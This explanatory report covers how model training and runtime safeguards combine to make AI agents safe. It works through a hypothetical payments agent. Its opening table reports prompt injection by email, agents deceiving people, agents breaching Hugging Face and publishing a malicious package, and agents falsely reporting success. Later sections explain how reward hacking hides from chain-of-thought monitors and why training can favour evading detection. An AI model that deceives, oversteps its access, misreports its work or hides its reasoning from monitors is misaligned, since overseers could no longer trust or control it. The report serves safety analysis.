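| Planted instructions in an email to the payments agent (hypothetical) | An attacker | Little if the agent believed the false invoice; a model trained to resist planted orders would make the attack costlier | A list of accounts would stop payments to strangers, but not inflated bills from real suppliers |
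| Deception of real people in AISI's test | The agents' pursuit of the task; in some runs, a faulty prompt | Agents would have stopped or asked for help | A restricted network would have kept them away from outsiders |
| OpenAI's agents entering Hugging Face | Habits learned in training; tasks no model had solved; messages from other agents | Agents would have given up on the tasks and ignored one another's unauthorised orders | Isolation failed; monitoring could have stopped the runs before the breach if staff had acted |
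| Malicious package published by Mythos 5 | Reckless pursuit of the task; an open connection and a false statement about it | The model would have stopped when it saw signs that the systems were real | Working isolation would have prevented it |
| False tip to the police | Instructions that did not mention forms | The model would have left the form blank | A ban on submitting forms would have blocked it |
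| False reports of success by programming agents | The agents' aims or habits | Agents would have reported what they had failed to do | Independent tests and control over merging would have caught many false reports |

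## How the two approaches support and weaken each other

In most of the 2026 incidents with software agents, either better training or a working limit would have prevented the harm, so developers have good reason to use both. The added safety depends on whether the two fail for the same reasons and whether work on one weakens the other.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety and work on the system in use "downstream" safety. They also asked what each field could learn from the other. Upstream researchers know what a model can do and keep testing it as it changes, while downstream engineers can trace how a failure could hurt someone in a particular setting and design the system so that no single failure does.

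The hazard and operability study, a standard method in the chemical industry, could link the two approaches. Engineers take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, too large or of the wrong substance. McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream research could add prompts to this list, such as reward hacking or distributional shift (a difference between conditions in training and in use). The table applies both sets of prompts to the payments agent.

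| Prompt | Origin | Possible failure of the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Engineering | It leaves a bill unpaid and the supplier stops deliveries |
| Unwanted | Engineering | It pays an invoice that the firm has already settled |
| Too much | Engineering | It overlooks a decimal point and pays 100 times the sum |
| Other than intended | Engineering | It pays the right sum to the wrong account |
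| Reward hacking | AI research | It marks disputed bills as settled, because training rewarded a short list of open bills |
| Distributional shift | AI research | It treats an invoice in an unfamiliar currency as if it were in euros |

The fit is poor in several places. Downstream engineers need to see how a design works, which nobody can do for a large model. They also do most of their analysis by hand, which is too slow for models that change every few months. McDermid and colleagues want tools that automate this analysis, perhaps by having general-purpose models search for their own failure modes.

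Analysing a part without knowing how it will be used is hard even in conventional engineering. In one case, a car maker might fit an electric motor at every wheel, only at the rear or in other arrangements, and covering all of these was more complex than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Some upstream risks also have no obvious place in a list of hazards. If thieves copy a model's parameters, the harm could appear in any industry. McDermid and colleagues compare such risks to an aircraft engine burst that cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers analyse these bursts separately from ordinary faults.

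### How much a second layer adds

If training leaves the payments agent vulnerable to 1% of fraudulent invoices and a guard misses 1% of them, one in 10,000 gets past both, provided the failures are independent.

Now let a fifth of the invoices that fool the agent do so for a reason that also defeats the guard, such as a perfect copy of a supplier's letterhead. The guard still misses 1% of the rest. The joint failure rate is:

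0.01 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.00208, or about 1 in 480

The shared cause makes joint failures about 21 times as common. It also determines which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the system | How often an invoice gets past every layer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 480 |
| Halve the guard's error rate on the other invoices | 1 in 490 |
| Add a third layer with the same weakness | 1 in 500 |
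| Halve the share of failures with a common cause | 1 in 920 |
| Halve the number of invoices that fool the agent | 1 in 960 |

Adding a layer or improving the guard does almost nothing here, because neither deals with the copied letterhead. Attackers will look for this kind of weakness. An attacker who knows only how to fool the agent gets past the guard about one time in five, but the letterhead trick works on both nearly every time.

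The most obvious shared cause of failure is building a guard on the same model as the system it checks. McDermid and colleagues warn that even different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. This matters in practice because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one advanced AI agent to monitor another as typical. A firm could choose a guard from a different developer, but both models may have learned from much of the same public text. The bank's own record of the supplier's account is a better check because it does not depend on the invoice.

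### How each approach helps the other

Better training reduces how often a system needs a runtime guard. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In tests Gray Swan published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

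At those rates, a guard that catches 99% of cheating would miss about one case in 10,000 tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 63 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It would also raise about 80 alarms with Astra and 6,200 with Flash. A small team can investigate 80 alarms properly, so a better-behaved model makes the people who review the alarms more effective too. The rates in ordinary work may differ from those in Gray Swan's scenarios.

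Guards in turn catch what training missed, which McDermid and colleagues call "the ones that got away". Guards also produce data about harms that happen too rarely for incident counts to be useful. Google DeepMind's safety framework proposed keeping the number of incidents below a set level, but for a catastrophe even one is too many. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each activation of a safeguard as an incident instead. If the payments agent's guard blocks three transfers in January and 30 in February, the developer has a warning before any money is lost.

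Developers can use such warnings in the next round of training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor.

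### The penalty that hid cheating

A model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor partly because developers usually do not grade it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training rewards the final answer and affects the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Grading the reasoning gives the model an incentive to leave those things out.

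In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change during the run |
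|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

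If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, there were 1,260 hacks by the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 112 to about 459, while those it openly mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have detected about 10% fewer hacks, even though the actual number had risen by 26%. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

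The penalty, a design-time measure, failed to stop the cheating and weakened the runtime monitor that should have caught it. This was a common-cause failure across the two approaches. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists safety training and the monitoring of reasoning as separate layers of the company's defence, but a mistake in training can damage both.

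Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, and it followed a smaller error of the same kind. The post estimates that somebody could have noticed the problem in a few hours and built a check against it in a couple of weeks. With 8% of episodes affected, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included an affected episode. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of that size would have had less than a 1% chance of revealing it.

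The effect on Claude is uncertain. One commenter argued that the exposure was harmless because the affected tasks, such as office work, are graded only on the result. Another replied that the grader might still mark down a stated intention to cheat. A third pointed out that Claude Opus 4.8 had much less exposure than Opus 4.7 but did not differ significantly from it in tests of hidden sabotage.

Training can also make a model's reasoning unreliable as evidence of its behaviour, even when developers don't grade that reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks that allowed cheating. When they added a common penalty for straying too far from a model's original behaviour, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

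### Why more training can teach evasion

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind such cases. An agent earns a reward for finishing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays if:

extra reward from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

With an extra reward of 7 points and a penalty of 50, breaking the rule increases the agent's expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 14%. A better monitor or a larger penalty changes the threshold, but training still favours anything that helps the agent avoid detection. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, and that improving the monitor leads to a contest in which even one loss for the developers might be unacceptable. The analysis shows that training can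 favour evasion, but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

The same incentive complicates learning from incidents. Suppose a payments agent has 100 bad habits and a monitor catches 80 of them. If developers train away exactly those 80, the monitor stops raising alerts, which looks like success, but the other 20 habits still cause harm. Developers can reduce this risk by correcting the cause of an incident, such as a training exercise that rewarded cheating, and by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only for measurement.

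Monitoring may become harder even without such mistakes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's study of two warning signs: how well a model can work without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text need less written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. According to the study, both signs are imperfect, but monitoring will probably get harder as models become more intelligent. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models a core pillar of its safety cases, so harder monitoring would weaken those cases. AISI's pre-release tests of new models also indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

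### What a second layer costs

A second layer can make people careless about the first. Suppose a bookkeeper checks every payment and misses 5% of the wrong ones. The firm then installs a guard that misses 10%. The bookkeeper trusts it, starts only glancing at the payments, and misses half of the wrong ones that remain. Together they miss 10% × 50% = 5%, so the firm is no safer than before it paid for the guard. The firm would have done better to test the bookkeeper and the guard together after the change.

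Layers also compete for money and computing power. Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who wrote *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, thinks monitoring an AI system may require more computation than running it. If so, monitoring would more than double the computing cost of processing each invoice. Barak proposes that developers always spend a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety research, monitoring and other protections. This would stop them from postponing safety work, but they would still have to divide that share between training and monitoring.

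Some protections make a system less useful to honest people. If 90% of those who ask a certain biology question have good reasons, a model that refuses to answer turns away nine of them for every person it stops. Barak therefore prefers to flag such questions for investigation, which doesn't interrupt the honest majority. Flagging means more surveillance, and Barak acknowledges the conflict with privacy.

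### What a safety case can rest on

Anyone writing a safety case has to argue that these layers make the system safe. McDermid and colleagues examine four kinds of safety argument that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed for advanced AI in 2024.

| Argument | Claim | What could undermine it for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting | It has no bank login but persuades an employee to send the money |
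| Control | Safeguards prevent the harm | The agent or an attacker finds a way past them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended | It behaves well only in tests |
| Deference | An AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges the model safe | The adviser and the agent have the same blind spot |

As models become more capable, developers have to rely on different arguments for safety. A weak model may be safe because it can do little. Once a model can do serious harm, the developer has to depend on safeguards, and once it might defeat those, on the model's own aims. Developers therefore come to rely less on runtime robustness and more on design-time alignment, where the evidence is weakest.

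McDermid and colleagues doubt the arguments at both ends of this scale. They question how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands the model, because the argument depends on the testers' skill. They describe deference as "AI is guarding AI" and consider it the argument most prone to common failures, especially if a model learned to game its evaluation. A different adviser trained on different data would reduce that risk.

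Real safety arguments combine several kinds of support. In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) relied on claims that the model was poor at complex deception and had no consistent dangerous goals, and on evidence about monitoring. The company also admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's full abilities. A model that deceived its testers could distort the evidence about both its abilities and its goals, so a reviewer should not treat those two claims as independent. Anthropic considers this possibility for each claim.

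Outsiders also need a way to check the evidence. *Toward High-Assurance AI* proposes separating the claims that a certain program ran, that it stayed within a stated limit, and that it is safe in the real world. A firm might prove that the approved version of its payments agent ran and that it paid only listed accounts, but neither proof would show that the firm owed the money. None of these technologies is ready yet for the largest models. McDermid and colleagues see promise in having a red team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, so that a regulator can read both.

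### Many layers or one strong one

Barak's case for layered defence draws on computer security, where protections take years to spread. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Barak concludes that developers have to build monitoring and other safety infrastructure before they need it.

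His preference for detection over prevention has a mathematical basis. Someone seeking dangerous help needs to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to avoid detection every time. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a monitor flags 5% of them, then after 50 independent attempts the person has about a 40% chance of having received an answer and a 92% chance of having been flagged at least once. This advantage depends on having time to respond, so detection is much more useful against someone who needs months to build a weapon than against a thief who needs one payment.

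The Singapore Consensus also organises its research agenda around defence in depth. The 2025 agenda covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 agenda, which followed more cases of misuse and malfunction, made society's ability to withstand failures a separate fourth area. The Singapore Consensus also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that some developers had not used layers of defence that were already available.

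The case against relying on layers is that having many can hide the lack of a strong one. Baum comes close to this view, arguing that better monitoring leaves the fundamental problem unsolved and wanting a training method in which more training brings more safety. Yudkowsky's advice to design an AI as if its fallbacks did not exist has a similar purpose.

A calculation shows why the objection is serious. Five independent layers that each fail 20% of the time fail together about once in 3,100 attempts. If a fifth of the first layer's failures have a cause that defeats every layer, all five fail together about once in 25 attempts. A single layer that fails once in 1,000 attempts would fail 40 times less often than that, and would be easier to test.

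Weak layers can still be useful. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, defences that had each failed alone did much better in combination. But downstream engineers, whose field developed layered protection, also want some parts that they can trust on their own, such as the simple emergency brake that Bloomfield and Rushby propose for cars.

Developers who use many layers should therefore be able to name the one that would still work if a single cause made all the others fail. For example, a list of approved accounts on the bank's computers could still block payments to strangers. A general-purpose office agent may have no such layer, and adding more AI monitors of the same kind would not provide one.
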